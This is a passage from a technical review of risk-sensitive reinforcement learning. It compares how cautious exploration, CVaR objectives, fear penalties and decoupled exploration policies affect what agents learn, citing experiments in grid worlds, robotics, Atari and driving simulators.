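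This version comes closest to using risk only during learning. Its objective approaches the plain task reward, so a learner that explored and trained for long enough should end up with the policy that maximises that reward. Any lasting difference from an ordinary DQN would then have to come from how training proceeded.

But the experiment still changes the car's behaviour and its objective together. Early on, the pulse affects the learned values, and the car uses those values to pick its actions. Both uses of the pulse fade on the same schedule. If a car crashes less in episode 60, it may have collected better data, or its network may still be influenced by the early pulse reward.

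The crash penalty may also differ between the two versions. If the mixing formula applies to the collision reward too, a collision counts for only −2.5, plus whatever the pulse adds, when $m$ is fixed at 0.25. In the decaying version, it already counts for −9 by episode 10. The longer episodes could therefore reflect a harsher penalty for crashing rather than cautious exploration. Isolating the effect of cautious exploration would require training the car's values on the plain reward from the first episode and adding the pulse prediction only when the car picks an action.

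### Risk aversion that shrinks exploration noise

A risk-averse objective can also interfere with the exploration it depends on. In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, the learner explores by drawing its policy's parameters from a normal distribution. The returns then vary partly because of the environment and partly because the learner tries different policies. The objective penalises both kinds of variation, so the learner can improve its score just by exploring less.

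The paper's toy problem has one parameter, θ, and the return is −|θ|, so the best value is 0. If μ is 5 and σ is 1, the average return is −5 and the entropic score at β = 1 is −5.5. Halving σ raises the score to about −5.1, although the policy is no closer to the optimum. The average return hardly changes, so at this distance a risk-neutral update barely changes σ. If σ shrinks too quickly, learning stalls before μ gets near 0.

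The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to return a badminton shuttlecock, using five random seeds. Moderately risk-averse training ended with a higher average return than risk-neutral training. No policy can have a higher average return than a fully optimised risk-neutral one, so the benefit must have come from the learning process rather than the different goal. The researchers had also hoped to train strokes of varying riskiness but failed, which they attributed to hardware limits and to exploration noise being mixed up with variation in the system. Here too, the risk-neutral learner belongs in the "neither" cell and the risk-averse learner in the "both" cell, because each explores with the policy it is optimising.

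A designer can prevent training from shrinking the exploration noise. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) train a policy that gives a single action for each state, and add noise of a fixed size when the agent collects data. They tested the method on three simulated robots that could earn reward by moving in either direction. On one side, every step added a random amount to the reward, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 for two of the robots and 7 for the third.

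This is a good test of risk aversion because the noisy side is no worse on average. Over 10 seeds, the agents learned to spend little time there, and their returns were comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. Every agent compared was risk-averse in both behaviour and objective, so the experiment fills only the "both" cell.

A grid-world experiment in the same paper comes close to adding the "neither" cell. With a risk parameter near zero, the agent behaved like an ordinary learner, and with moderate risk aversion it took a longer path away from a cliff. At ten times that strength, the exponentials in the value function became so extreme that the agent could not reach the goal. This was a numerical failure, though the result on its own could be mistaken for extreme caution.

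### Updates that ignore successful episodes

Objectives that count only the worst returns, such as CVaR, can also leave an agent with few episodes to learn from. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly according to the returns that follow. The standard version for CVaR runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the fraction α with the lowest returns, so with 400 episodes and α = 5%, it learns from 20.

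Their Guarded Maze has a short path and a long path to a target worth 16 points. Each step subtracts a point, up to 32 in total. In one episode out of five, a guard on the short path takes points from the agent, 32 on average. The short path has the better average return, but the long path has the better CVaR. During training, the standard CVaR learner took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the learner never updated on them.

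The policy could learn little from the worst episodes. In most batches, none of them reached the target or the guard, and all had the same return of −32. The update weights each episode by the difference between its return and the cut-off for the worst 5%. That cut-off was also −32, so every weight was zero and the policy stopped changing.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and show how hard it is to escape. Suppose that a share β of episodes, larger than α, is tied for the worst return. With batches of $N$ episodes, the probability of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

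$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

For β = 25%, α = 5% and $N$ = 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million, and it shrinks as the batch size grows.

The data contained plenty of good episodes, so this failure differs from the coverage problems in the two-route example. The CVaR objective itself favours the long path, but the update rule discarded the evidence for it. An experimenter who switched from average return to CVaR and saw the agent stop reaching the target could easily blame the objective for a fault in the optimiser.

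Greenberg and colleagues' remedy is to start risk-neutral, with α = 1 so that every episode counts, and lower α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. In the maze, this let the learner use the successful episodes, but it settled on the short path, as a risk-neutral learner would. They therefore added a sampler that makes dangerous conditions more common during training, in this case guards that appear more often and impose larger penalties. With the sampler alone, the learner still missed the successful episodes. It learned the long path only when the two methods were combined.

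In a driving game, the combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines, while the standard CVaR learner did worse on CVaR than a risk-neutral learner. But the sampler requires control over the training environment, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

The risk-neutral learner belongs under "neither" and the standard CVaR learner under "both", since each learns from its own policy's episodes. The combined method doesn't fit the four cells well, because its objective is risk-averse but its sampler steers training toward danger, and does so by changing the environment rather than the agent's choice of actions.

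In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) warn that starting with risk-neutral training can leave the policy stuck near the risk-neutral optimum if the CVaR optimum is far away. They instead keep every episode and reduce any return above a cap to the cap. They prove that maximising the average capped return gives a CVaR-optimal policy if the cap equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns. In the two-route example with α = 0.1, the right cap is 6. It lowers the short route's average return from 7 to 3.2 and leaves the long route's at 6, while successful trips still contribute to learning.

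The right cap is unknown at the start, so the method estimates it from the current policy's returns. If that policy is very poor, the estimated cap would be so low that success and failure looked the same again. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set a minimum cap slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing. Their method consistently outperformed the CVaR baselines in their tests. The capped learner and the CVaR baselines are cautious in both behaviour and objective. Another baseline maximises average return and belongs in the "neither" cell.

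### Learned penalties since 2025

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a few example sequences that lead to danger. A memory network compares the agent's recent views with these examples and turns the similarity into a negative reward. The agent can therefore learn to avoid a fatal state without first dying in it. In the test task, walking into the street ends the episode with no penalty from the environment, and the agent learned to stay out of the street. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of avoidance behaviour that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders. The penalty is part of the reward the agent learns from, so the fear agent belongs in the "both" cell.

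Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a weight instead of subtracting a penalty. A learned critic predicts future safety costs, and adding the costs so far gives an estimated total $C$. With a limit $d$ and a constant $b$ above 1, the weight is

$$f = \frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\,\big(1-b^{\,C-d}\big)$$

For $b$ = 3 and $d$ = 25, the weight is above 0.99 at a total cost of 20. It falls to 0.67 at 24, to 0 at 25 and to −8 at 27. The agent therefore learns from almost the plain reward until its total cost nears the limit. But the scheme relies on positive rewards. On the cliff grid, where each step earns −1, a weight of −8 would turn every step into a gain of 8, so the agent would be rewarded for breaking the limit. Zhang and Guo report a better overall balance of reward and safety than several earlier methods. Their agent also belongs in the "both" cell, because the policy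 that trains on the weighted reward collects the data.

The largest recent gains come from a system that uses its risk signal in several places. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, compute a fear score from predicted safety costs and the uncertainty of a learned model of traffic. When the score passes a threshold, an expert policy takes over the car. The learner also imitates the expert's actions and subtracts the fear score from its learning target, and again when it updates its policy.

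They tested the system on 100 held-out traffic scenarios, modified so that other cars behaved dangerously. The collision rate was 43.8% for an ordinary learner, 29.0% for an earlier method with a learned fear signal, and 13.2% for the new system. The new system averaged 7.9 metres per second, compared with 8.4 for the ordinary learner, so it did not avoid collisions by driving very slowly.

These differences are big, but they come from comparing whole systems, with the ordinary learner in "neither" and the new one in "both". The new system also learned from an expert, which may account for much of the gap. Its uncertainty term is questionable too, because Hu and colleagues describe it as epistemic but calculate it by averaging the noise that each of several models predicts. Disagreement between the models would be a better sign of ignorance. With the average, the car could keep treating a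 situation as risky even when it knows the situation well, because the situation is inherently unpredictable.

*BCPPO* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective, although only for a single update. The experiment updates two copies of a partly trained policy on the same data, in the same order, with the risk penalty on for only one. In all five saved models with an active penalty, actions with higher risk scores tended to become less likely in the penalised copy than in the other. The rank correlation was weak, at −0.12 (95% interval −0.22 to −0.04), and an ordinary linear regression was inconclusive.

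Because the two copies share their data, the difference between them comes only from the objective. The test measures this difference over one step, in the two cells where the data come from the method's own risk-aware training. The paper notes that the test establishes the direction of one update, not that the final policy is safer. Showing that would require training both copies to the end on the same data.

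## Experiments that use risk only to choose actions during training

An agent can use a risk signal to choose its actions during training while keeping that signal out of the learning target. In the four-way design, this is the cell with penalised behaviour and a plain objective. Law argued for this approach early and explicitly in a 2005 thesis, which contains the three objections to risk-adjusted values that García and Fernández later listed, including the loss of the true long-term return. Law wanted an exploration method that reacts to immediate danger "while leaving the action values untouched". Keeping the risk signal separate from the action values also lets the agent change how heavily it weighs danger without relearning those values.

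### Law's risk measure

Law scores the risk of an action by how unpredictable its outcome is and how bad its immediate reward is:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) = \lambda\,H(s,a) - (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]}{\max_{a'}\big|\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a']\big|}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the next state. It is 0 if the outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments.

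Neither term measures danger very well. Entropy ignores how bad the outcomes are, so a 5% chance of a scratch counts as much as a 5% chance of a wreck. The reward term reflects losses, but only relative to the other actions in the same state. If every action has an expected loss, the worst one gets the full penalty, whether it loses 0.8 or 0.001.

The agent combines the risk score with the action value into a risk-adjusted utility:

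$$U(s,a) = p\,[1-\mathrm{Risk}(s,a)] + (1-p)\,Q(s,a)$$

It then applies Boltzmann choice to $U$ instead of $Q$. At $p = 0$ this is ordinary Boltzmann exploration, and at $p = 1$ the agent ignores the action values.

Raising $p$ makes the agent more cautious but also more random, because it shrinks the differences between action values. Suppose two actions are equally risky and one is worth 0.2 less. At Law's temperature of 0.05, the agent picks the worse action 2% of the time with $p = 0$ and 17% of the time with $p = 0.6$. Law noticed that the rule makes bad actions more likely and left a better choice function to future work.

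### The cliff worlds

Law tested the method on two 20-by-20 grids, one with a cliff close to the agent's path and one with a cliff far away. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, falling gave −1, and either ended the episode. One move in five slipped to a neighbouring square. Each agent trained for 100 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

When the agent had the true transition probabilities from the start, intermediate values of $p$ did best. Agents with these values scored higher than agents using ordinary Boltzmann exploration from the beginning of training.

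At $p = 1$, the agent wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode and still fell in about 70% of episodes. It fell only about once every 57,000 steps, but its episodes were long because its actions weren't directed at the goal.

Yet the same agent did fairly well in tests. Law doesn't state how the agent chose its test actions, but the tests most likely used the learned action values with the risk rule off, as a test of exploration should, because under the training rule the agent would have kept wandering and falling. Its average score would then have been about −0.4 if its other episodes ended at the goal.

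Two features of the experiment favour caution. First, the agents got the same number of episodes, not the same number of steps, so an agent that avoided falls collected more data. At $p = 1$ it took about 4 million steps, an average of 2,500 for every action in every state, and Law suggests that this is why it scored well in testing. In the two-route example, by contrast, caution deprived the robot of data. Second, ordinary steps carry no penalty, so a long detour loses reward only through discounting. Caution would look less attractive in the standard cliff task, where every step loses a point.

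An agent in a new environment has to estimate the transition probabilities by counting what follows each action. With a learned model, Sarsa needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score. Its test scores could end below those of plain Boltzmann exploration near the close cliff, but stayed above them in the world with the distant cliff. Q-learning kept its advantage over Boltzmann exploration near the close cliff, even with a learned model.

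### Does optimality survive in the limit?

Law concedes that cautious exploration may lead to a worse policy in finite training, but adds that for $p$ below 1 "optimality can still be achieved in the limit". For Q-learning this is correct, given suitable step sizes, and the condition on $p$ isn't even necessary. Boltzmann choice at a fixed temperature keeps trying every action, including at $p = 1$. (The experiments used a fixed step size of 0.25, so the values would have kept fluctuating.)

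For Sarsa, a $p$ below 1 is not enough, because Sarsa's action values reflect the cautious behaviour, and Law kept both $p$ and the temperature fixed. The claim that risk leaves action values unchanged therefore holds for Q-learning, although the thesis concentrates on Sarsa and puts most of the Q-learning results in an appendix.

The results near the close cliff are only weak evidence for this difference. They fit it, since both learners used the same exploration rule, but a hundred episodes is far from the limit, and Law notes that Q-learning generally reached higher scores than Sarsa.

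When training is finite, the risk rule can change the final route. Law compared the two terms of the risk measure on the grid with slippery squares, using agents whose rewards did not include risk. With entropy alone, the learned route stayed far from those squares, and with the reward term alone it passed close by. Ordinary Boltzmann exploration led to a route straight through them.

A fixed level of caution can also be the wrong one. Law describes a world where a cliff separates the agent from its food, so a cautious agent stays on the safe side until it runs out of resources. Yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, avoid this mistake. Caraco and colleagues let them choose between a feeder that always gave three seeds and one that gave none or six with equal probability. The birds preferred the steady feeder at 19°C, when three seeds were enough to live on, and the gamble at 1°C, when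 three were too few. Law suggests varying $p$ during training but leaves open how.

### Bonuses from the upper half of the return distribution

Later researchers did vary the risk level, mostly in agents that learn the whole distribution of returns. Such an agent needs no separate risk model, because the learned distribution already includes the spread. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, used it to make the agent more adventurous. Their agent picks the action with the highest

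$$Q(s,a) + c_t\,\sigma_+(s,a), \qquad c_t = 50\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}$$

Here $\sigma_+$ measures how far the upper half of the distribution extends above the median, and $t$ is the number of training steps. The bonus depends only on possible outcomes better than the median, so it ignores possible falls in the two-route example. Both routes would get a bonus of zero, because all of the short route's spread lies below its median.

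The weight $c_t$ has to shrink because the learned spread includes randomness in the payoffs as well as the learner's uncertainty about them. Mavrin and colleagues demonstrated this with ten slot machines, where the best machine's payoffs had a standard deviation of 1 and the others' had 5. The learner kept favouring the more variable machines with a constant weight, but did much better when the weight shrank. The weight is about 4.2 at step 1,000 and 0.06 at step 10 million, when their Atari training ended.

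Across 49 Atari games, the method collected on average 483% more reward during training than the same distributional learner with ε-greedy exploration. A few games where the baseline scored almost nothing can heavily inflate such an average, but the median score relative to human players also rose, and the method outperformed the baseline in 12 of 14 games known to be hard.

Mavrin and colleagues also trained a car in the driving simulator CARLA. They tested the same trained model with two rules for choosing actions, one using the mean return and the other the 10% quantile. Because the learned values stayed the same, the comparison isolates the effect of a risk rule in deployment. They conclude that the quantile rule improved almost every measure of safety. With that rule, the car drove 4.55 km between episodes of driving in the opposite lane, compared with 1.35 km under the mean rule, and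 it never hit a static object.

The collision rates make this conclusion doubtful. With the cautious quantile rule, the car hit another car every 0.70 km, compared with every 1.53 km with the mean rule. Over the distances driven, that is about 150 collisions with cars instead of 64. Including pedestrians and static objects, the totals are about 152 for the quantile rule and 98 for the mean rule. However, the average impact with other cars was less than half as strong with the quantile rule.

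### Random risk criteria

A shrinking bonus can still distort the data for a long time. Cho, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, call this a "one-sided tendency on risk". Their example is a chain of five states with the agent in the middle. The reward is about 10 at the left end and either about 5 or about 13, with equal probability, at the right end. The right end averages 9, so the agent should go left. But with the bonus of Mavrin and colleagues, the agent would still rate the right side higher after 100,000 steps, even if it had learned both distributions exactly.

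Cho and colleagues replace the fixed preference with a random one. At every step, their agent draws random weights for the quantiles of the return and picks the action with the highest weighted average. The weights sometimes emphasise good outcomes and sometimes bad ones. If the robot in the two-route example represented each route by 20 quantiles, and one of the short route's quantiles was a fall, then with weights at full strength it would take the short route about 87% of the time and the long route 13%. It would collect data on both routes, while the mean rule always picks the short one and a strict CVaR rule always picks the long one.

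If an action's estimated returns are lower than another's at every quantile, the agent won't choose it under any weights. Unlike ε-greedy, the agent therefore spends no steps on clearly inferior actions. But if unlucky early data make a good action look worse at every quantile, random weights won't lead the agent to try it again.

The weights become more equal as training continues, and the bound on their effect shrinks as $t^{-1.001}$. Because these bounds have a finite sum, Cho and colleagues can prove that the average returns converge to the ordinary risk-neutral optimum. The proof assumes exact updates of every state and action, so it doesn't cover learning from samples. They also report better results than other distributional methods on 55 Atari games.

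### Scheduled and adaptive risk levels

Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, set the risk schedule in advance. Their agents are teams of units in the strategy game StarCraft II. At first, the agents average only the top quarter of each action's return distribution. The range then widens steadily to the full distribution. In some runs it later narrows to the bottom quarter, which makes the agents risk-averse.

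The risk level changes over at most 50,000 of the 8 million training steps, yet this sometimes made a large difference to the final results. In one of the hardest scenarios, the win rate rose from 4% with a fixed neutral level to 52% with a schedule ending at neutral. With a risk-averse final level, it rose from 0.2% to 61%. Schedules ending at neutral improved results in six of the eight scenarios, but in another very hard one the win rate fell from 0.6% to zero. A permanently risk-seeking level failed in every scenario, and longer schedules did worse. Each result comes from only five runs, so a few runs that failed to learn could account for part of the largest gaps.

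A later paper, *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration For Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses only the schedule from the upper quantiles to the full distribution.

*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent set its own risk level. The agent trains 10 or more networks and uses their disagreement about an action's value to measure its ignorance. It chooses actions by applying CVaR to this disagreement at a level α between 0.1 and 1. After each step, it looks for the α that would have made the measured risk change least over training so far, adds a small random perturbation, and uses the result for the next step. Each network's own value estimates remain risk-neutral towards chance in the environment.

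In a drone navigation task, this method reached the target more often than a risk-neutral agent but did not make the drone safer. On the most crowded course, it reached the target in 64% of test runs and collided in 28%, compared with 52% and 25% for the risk-neutral agent. Neither outcome occurred in 8% of its runs, compared with 23% for the risk-neutral agent. On the less crowded courses, it also reached the target more often and collided slightly more often.

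An ablation on a packing problem with no randomness gives clearer evidence about the adaptive risk level. When Wu and colleagues fixed α at 1, which makes the agent neutral towards its own ignorance, it received less reward early in training than with the adaptive level. The best order of risk levels remains unclear. In a pole-balancing task, a hand-made schedule that went from cautious to bolder and back to cautious beat every fixed level they tried. By contrast, the adaptive rule started bold and became cautious later in the drone and packing tasks.

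These methods also differ in whether they end with a risk-neutral policy.

| Method | Risk in training actions | Is the final policy risk-neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Q-learning | fixed weight on a danger score | yes in the limit, if the agent then acts on plain values |
| Law, Sarsa | the same | not in general, because the values include the cautious behaviour |
| Mavrin and colleagues | shrinking bonus for the upper half | nearly, once the bonus is small, but without a proof |
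| Cho and colleagues | random weights that become equal | yes, with a proof for exact updates |
| Oh and colleagues | schedule that starts with the top quarter | only if the schedule ends at the full distribution |
| Wu and colleagues | CVaR of the networks' disagreement | neutral towards chance, but not towards remaining ignorance |

Some of these methods also separate behaviour from the objective less fully than Q-learning does. Mavrin and colleagues' algorithm uses the bonus to pick the next action in the learning target, and Cho and colleagues' algorithm uses the random weights. Risk therefore affects the learned values until the bonus or the weights have faded.

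### Fear as a bias on human choices

People may also keep danger and value apart. Psychologists distinguish instrumental learning, in which people learn actions from their consequences, from Pavlovian responses, such as automatically pulling back from something associated with pain. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, model the two as separate systems. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each action from all rewards and punishments. A second system learns $V_p(s)$, the expected future punishment in each state, and adds it to the score of withdrawal actions only:

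$$\text{score}(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega\,V_p(s)$$

The scores of other actions include only the first term, and the agent uses Boltzmann selection on the scores to choose an action. As in Law's formula, a larger weight on danger also shrinks the differences between action values.

Mahajan and colleagues contrast this fear bias with maximising CVaR. In their view, a CVaR agent correctly optimises the wrong objective, while an agent with the fear bias still pursues ordinary return, which is the right objective, but solves for it incorrectly.

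The experiments compared fixed values of ω with a flexible one that follows a running average of the size of the agent's prediction errors. In a grid world with painful squares, raising a fixed ω to 0.5 reduced the pain over 1,000 episodes but increased the number of steps to the goal. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both. The flexible agent had almost as little pain as the one at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

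The comparison somewhat favored the flexible agent, because Mahajan and colleagues tuned its two settings for each environment, while the fixed agents had only three values of ω. All the agents with a fear bias also had an advantage over plain Q-learning, because their withdrawal actions came from earlier training on the punishments in the same grid. The researchers treat this training as a stand-in for evolution.

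The flexible bias did not disappear either. One move in ten went in an unintended direction, so prediction errors continued even after the agent knew the grid well. ω settled at 0.42. The results cover pain and effort during learning and do not include a test with the bias removed.

Two further simulations tested for drawbacks of a fixed bias. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1, and the right arm to a reward of 1 through painful squares. The right arm was slightly better overall, and plain Q-learning chose the two about equally often. As ω rose, the agent increasingly chose the smaller reward. In a grid with three routes, a bias of up to 0.7 reduced pain, but a stronger one increased both pain and steps. Like Law's agent at $p = 1$, the most cautious agent stayed in safe squares for so long that accidental moves into danger added up.

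Mahajan and colleagues attribute these drawbacks to uneven sampling, which keeps the value of the distant reward from spreading back to earlier states. Their value maps can't fully establish this, because they computed the maps on-policy, from a separate value function that the agent didn't use to choose actions. Low values on a map could mean that the agent lacked data, or that its cautious behaviour rarely collected the reward.

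In the human experiment, 28 healthy volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and met jellyfish of four colours. On each of 240 trials, they either touched the jellyfish or pulled back, and could get a painful electric shock. For two colours, the correct action avoided the shock 80% of the time. For the other two, the shock came half the time whatever the person did in the first half of the experiment, but the correct action began to help in the second half. Participants received 89 shocks on average. Random choices would have led to about 120, and perfect choices from the first trial to about 66.

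A model with a flexible fear bias predicted people's choices better than a model with a fixed one, whether or not the models also had to predict reaction times. Simpler measures of the bias, taken directly from choices and reaction times, showed no significant effect. Mahajan and colleagues explain that these measures can't distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one.

The experiment also only ever made the shocks more controllable, so a bias that weakened for another reason, such as people growing used to the shocks, could produce a similar pattern. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable over time. If uncertainty controls the bias, people should then withdraw more often again.

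## Experiments that train separate exploration and final policies

Law's rule and its successors adjust a single set of learned values when the agent chooses an action. An agent can separate its behaviour during training from its objective more fully by training two policies, one to collect data and one to use after training. Each has its own objective, and both learn from the same replay buffer, which stores the state, action, reward and next state of every step.

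This is possible because off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn about one policy from another policy's actions. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that the policy an algorithm is improving "need not be used for exploration at all". Ordinary ε-greedy Q-learning already separates the two weakly, since its final policy drops the random moves. A trained exploration policy can also plan a route to a distant part of the environment that the final policy would have no reason to visit.

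### DEEP

*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) presents DEEP, a system that trains separate exploration and final policies. DEEP trains its exploration policy with a novelty bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N$ is roughly how often the agent has taken action $a$ in or near state $s$.

Most earlier methods add such a bonus to the reward, which causes two problems. First, the bonus biases the learned policy until it fades, which happens slowly. After 10,000 visits it is still 0.01, which would add 1 to the return if the agent received it on every step with γ = 0.99. Second, the bonus keeps changing. The replay buffer fills up with old bonuses for states that are no longer new, and an agent that updates its policy only between episodes may walk to the most novel state and stay there until the episode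 ends.

DEEP avoids both problems as follows:

1. The task policy learns from the task reward alone.
2. The exploration policy learns from the bonus alone. DEEP recalculates the bonus at every update, and it updates this policy faster than usual so that it keeps up with the changes. Actions with few visits get an exploration value close to the maximum possible.
3. During training, the agent acts on the product of the two policies, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the task policy gives action $a$ a probability of $p(a)$ and the exploration policy gives it $q(a)$, the agent takes it with probability

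$$\frac{p(a)\,q(a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,q(a')}$$

4. In tests, the task policy acts alone.

DEEP draws several actions from the task policy, then picks one of them at random, weighting each by its probability under the exploration policy. The agent therefore rarely tries an action to which the task policy assigns very low probability.

Whitney and colleagues first compared three learners on a 40 × 40 grid with one goal, starting each with 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy. Plain Q-learning quickly found the best route and then followed it in every episode. The learner with a novelty bonus in its reward kept exploring even in tests, because its final policy had also been trained on the bonus. DEEP's task policy learned as fast as plain Q-learning, while its behaviour policy explored far more of the grid than the learner with the bonus.

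The next experiments used four simulated control tasks, with eight random seeds each. The base learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains a policy network (the actor) and value networks (the critics). On the original tasks, where exploration is easy, adding the bonus to the reward made SAC much worse on two of the four, and DEEP did as well as plain SAC or slightly better. On versions with sparse rewards and a narrow range of starting positions, adding the bonus to the reward helped SAC on two tasks and hurt it on two, while DEEP learned fastest.

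In the four-way design, with novelty in place of risk, SAC is the "neither" cell, the learner with the bonus in its reward is "both", and DEEP uses the bonus only in behaviour. The difference between DEEP and the "both" learner can't be attributed to the objective alone, because DEEP's exploration policy also adapts faster and so collects different data. A little more evidence comes from an ablation that learned separate values for reward and novelty but trained a single policy on their sum. It never beat the learner with the bonus in its reward, so splitting the values was apparently not enough without a final policy that leaves novelty out.

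DEEP doesn't always explore better than SAC. In a corridor with a tiny goal close to the start, SAC's random moves found the goal sooner than DEEP's systematic search.

### Decoupled RL

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) separates the policies more completely. The exploration policy collects all the training data and learns from the task reward plus a weighted novelty bonus. The final policy learns from that data using only the task reward.

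One version trains the final policy with Q-learning. The others use actor-critic methods that are normally on-policy, and correct for the mismatch by weighting each action by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a\mid s)}$$

If the final policy takes the short route 73% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 12% of the time, each short-route episode in the data gets a weight of about six. If the exploration policy takes that route only once in a thousand episodes, the weight rises to about 730, and a single fall can dominate the update.

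Schäfer and colleagues tested the methods on DeepSea grids and on corridors where the agent has to stop and stay at a goal, which conflicts with looking for novelty. The decoupled methods worked with a wider range of bonus weights, and in some tasks they reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes.

The average returns over training are more mixed. With the same actor-critic learner and counting bonus, the decoupled version did better in three of the four longer corridors but clearly worse on DeepSea grids of size 14 (0.65 against 0.94) and 20 (0.42 against 0.74). The Q-learning version was among the best methods on DeepSea but failed in the corridors, where its average return was negative in 11 of 12 combinations of task and bonus.

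Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the two policies had become too different. Some of the drops in return coincided with unstable weights ρ. Training the exploration policy on the bonus alone made the policies diverge further. Penalizing their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, kept the policies similar and made returns steadier.

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the benefit depends on the method. Its ablation changes only whether the learning target picks the next action by value alone or by value plus bonus. Leaving the bonus out generally worked better for the paper's own method. Two other bonus methods outperformed the paper's method when the bonus was included, but failed without it.

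### From a novelty bonus to a risk function

Neither DEEP nor Decoupled RL uses a risk function, but DEEP's mechanism would work with one. Suppose the exploration policy in the two-route example learned from the penalty $-40F$ instead of a bonus. It would value the short route at −2 and the long one at 0, so at temperature 1 it would take the short route 12% of the time. The task policy takes the short route 73% of the time, and the rescaled product of the two policies takes it 27% of the time. This matches the penalised behaviour policy in the original example, because multiplying two Boltzmann policies adds their values. The task values stay at 7 and 6.

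Separate exploration values can also reflect danger at later steps, which a penalty at the moment of choice cannot do. But Q-learning calculates them as if the robot will act as cautiously as possible from then on. On a ledge where the robot can still turn back before the dangerous last step, the first step would look safe, even though the combined behaviour policy might well continue. Learning the exploration values with Sarsa would avoid this, because Sarsa uses the actions the robot actually takes.

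DEEP's mechanism applies to risk penalties better than its results do. Its novelty bonus widens coverage. A risk penalty narrows coverage, so DEEP's success is weak evidence that a task policy can learn from cautious data. The novelty bonus also fades with experience, but an accurate risk function will always give the short route a 5% chance of a fall. A risk penalty in the reward therefore biases the policy permanently, so a designer who wants the plain objective has even more reason to keep the penalty out of the reward.

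### A pessimistic learner with an optimistic explorer

Some researchers give the two policies opposite attitudes to uncertainty. Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, do this in Dual Actor-Critic. By "risk" they mean uncertainty in the value estimates, which they measure by how much two critics disagree. Let $m(s,a)$ be the mean of the two critics' estimates and $d(s,a)$ their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the difference. Leaving out a term that rewards randomness, the learning target is

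$$r + \gamma\,\big[m(s',a') - 0.2\,d(s',a')\big]$$

where the pessimistic actor chooses $a'$. This actor maximises the same lowered estimate, and it is the one that acts in tests. An optimistic actor collects all the training data and maximises

$$m(s,a) + \beta\,d(s,a) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where KL is the divergence between the two actors. The weight β starts at 1, and the algorithm adjusts β and τ to hold the divergence near a fixed target.

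Suppose both critics estimate the value of one action at 6.9, but for a second action one critic estimates 6 and the other 8. The pessimistic actor scores the actions 6.9 and 6.8, so it chooses the first. The optimistic actor, with β at 1, scores them 6.9 and 8, so it tries the second, and the result helps resolve the critics' disagreement about that action.

Nauman and Cygan compared Dual Actor-Critic with five other methods on 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with ten seeds each. It matched the final score of the best of the other methods after 60% of the training steps, and used about 15% more computing time than SAC. Part of the gain over SAC may come from a less pessimistic target. SAC uses the lower of the two critics' estimates, which amounts to a weight of 1 on their disagreement, while Dual Actor-Critic uses a weight of 0.2.

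The ablations cover 15 of the tasks, with either 2 or 16 updates per step. When the optimistic actor served as both the exploration policy and the final policy, the agent reached only 8% of the full method's score with 2 updates and 17% with 16. Optimism helped with data collection but made the final policy much worse. Removing the KL penalty cut the score to 42% and 77%, respectively, probably because the two actors then diverged, as in Decoupled RL.

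This pessimism guards against estimation errors and shrinks as the critics' estimates converge. A well-trained Dual Actor-Critic agent would take the short route in the two-route example, because its critics' estimates would converge to 7.

### Optimistic exploration for a risk-averse objective

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), which trains a final policy that is cautious about randomness in the cost. This policy maximises return while keeping the CVaR of the cost, the average over the worst episodes, below a limit $c$. As in other constrained methods, a penalty weight λ on the cost rises when the CVaR exceeds the limit.

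The exploration policy starts from the final policy's average action $\mu$ and shifts it:

$$\mu_{\text{explore}} = \mu + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma\, g}{\lVert g\rVert_{\Sigma}}, \qquad g = \nabla_a\big[\,Q_R^{+} - \bar\lambda\, Q_C^{-}\,\big]$$

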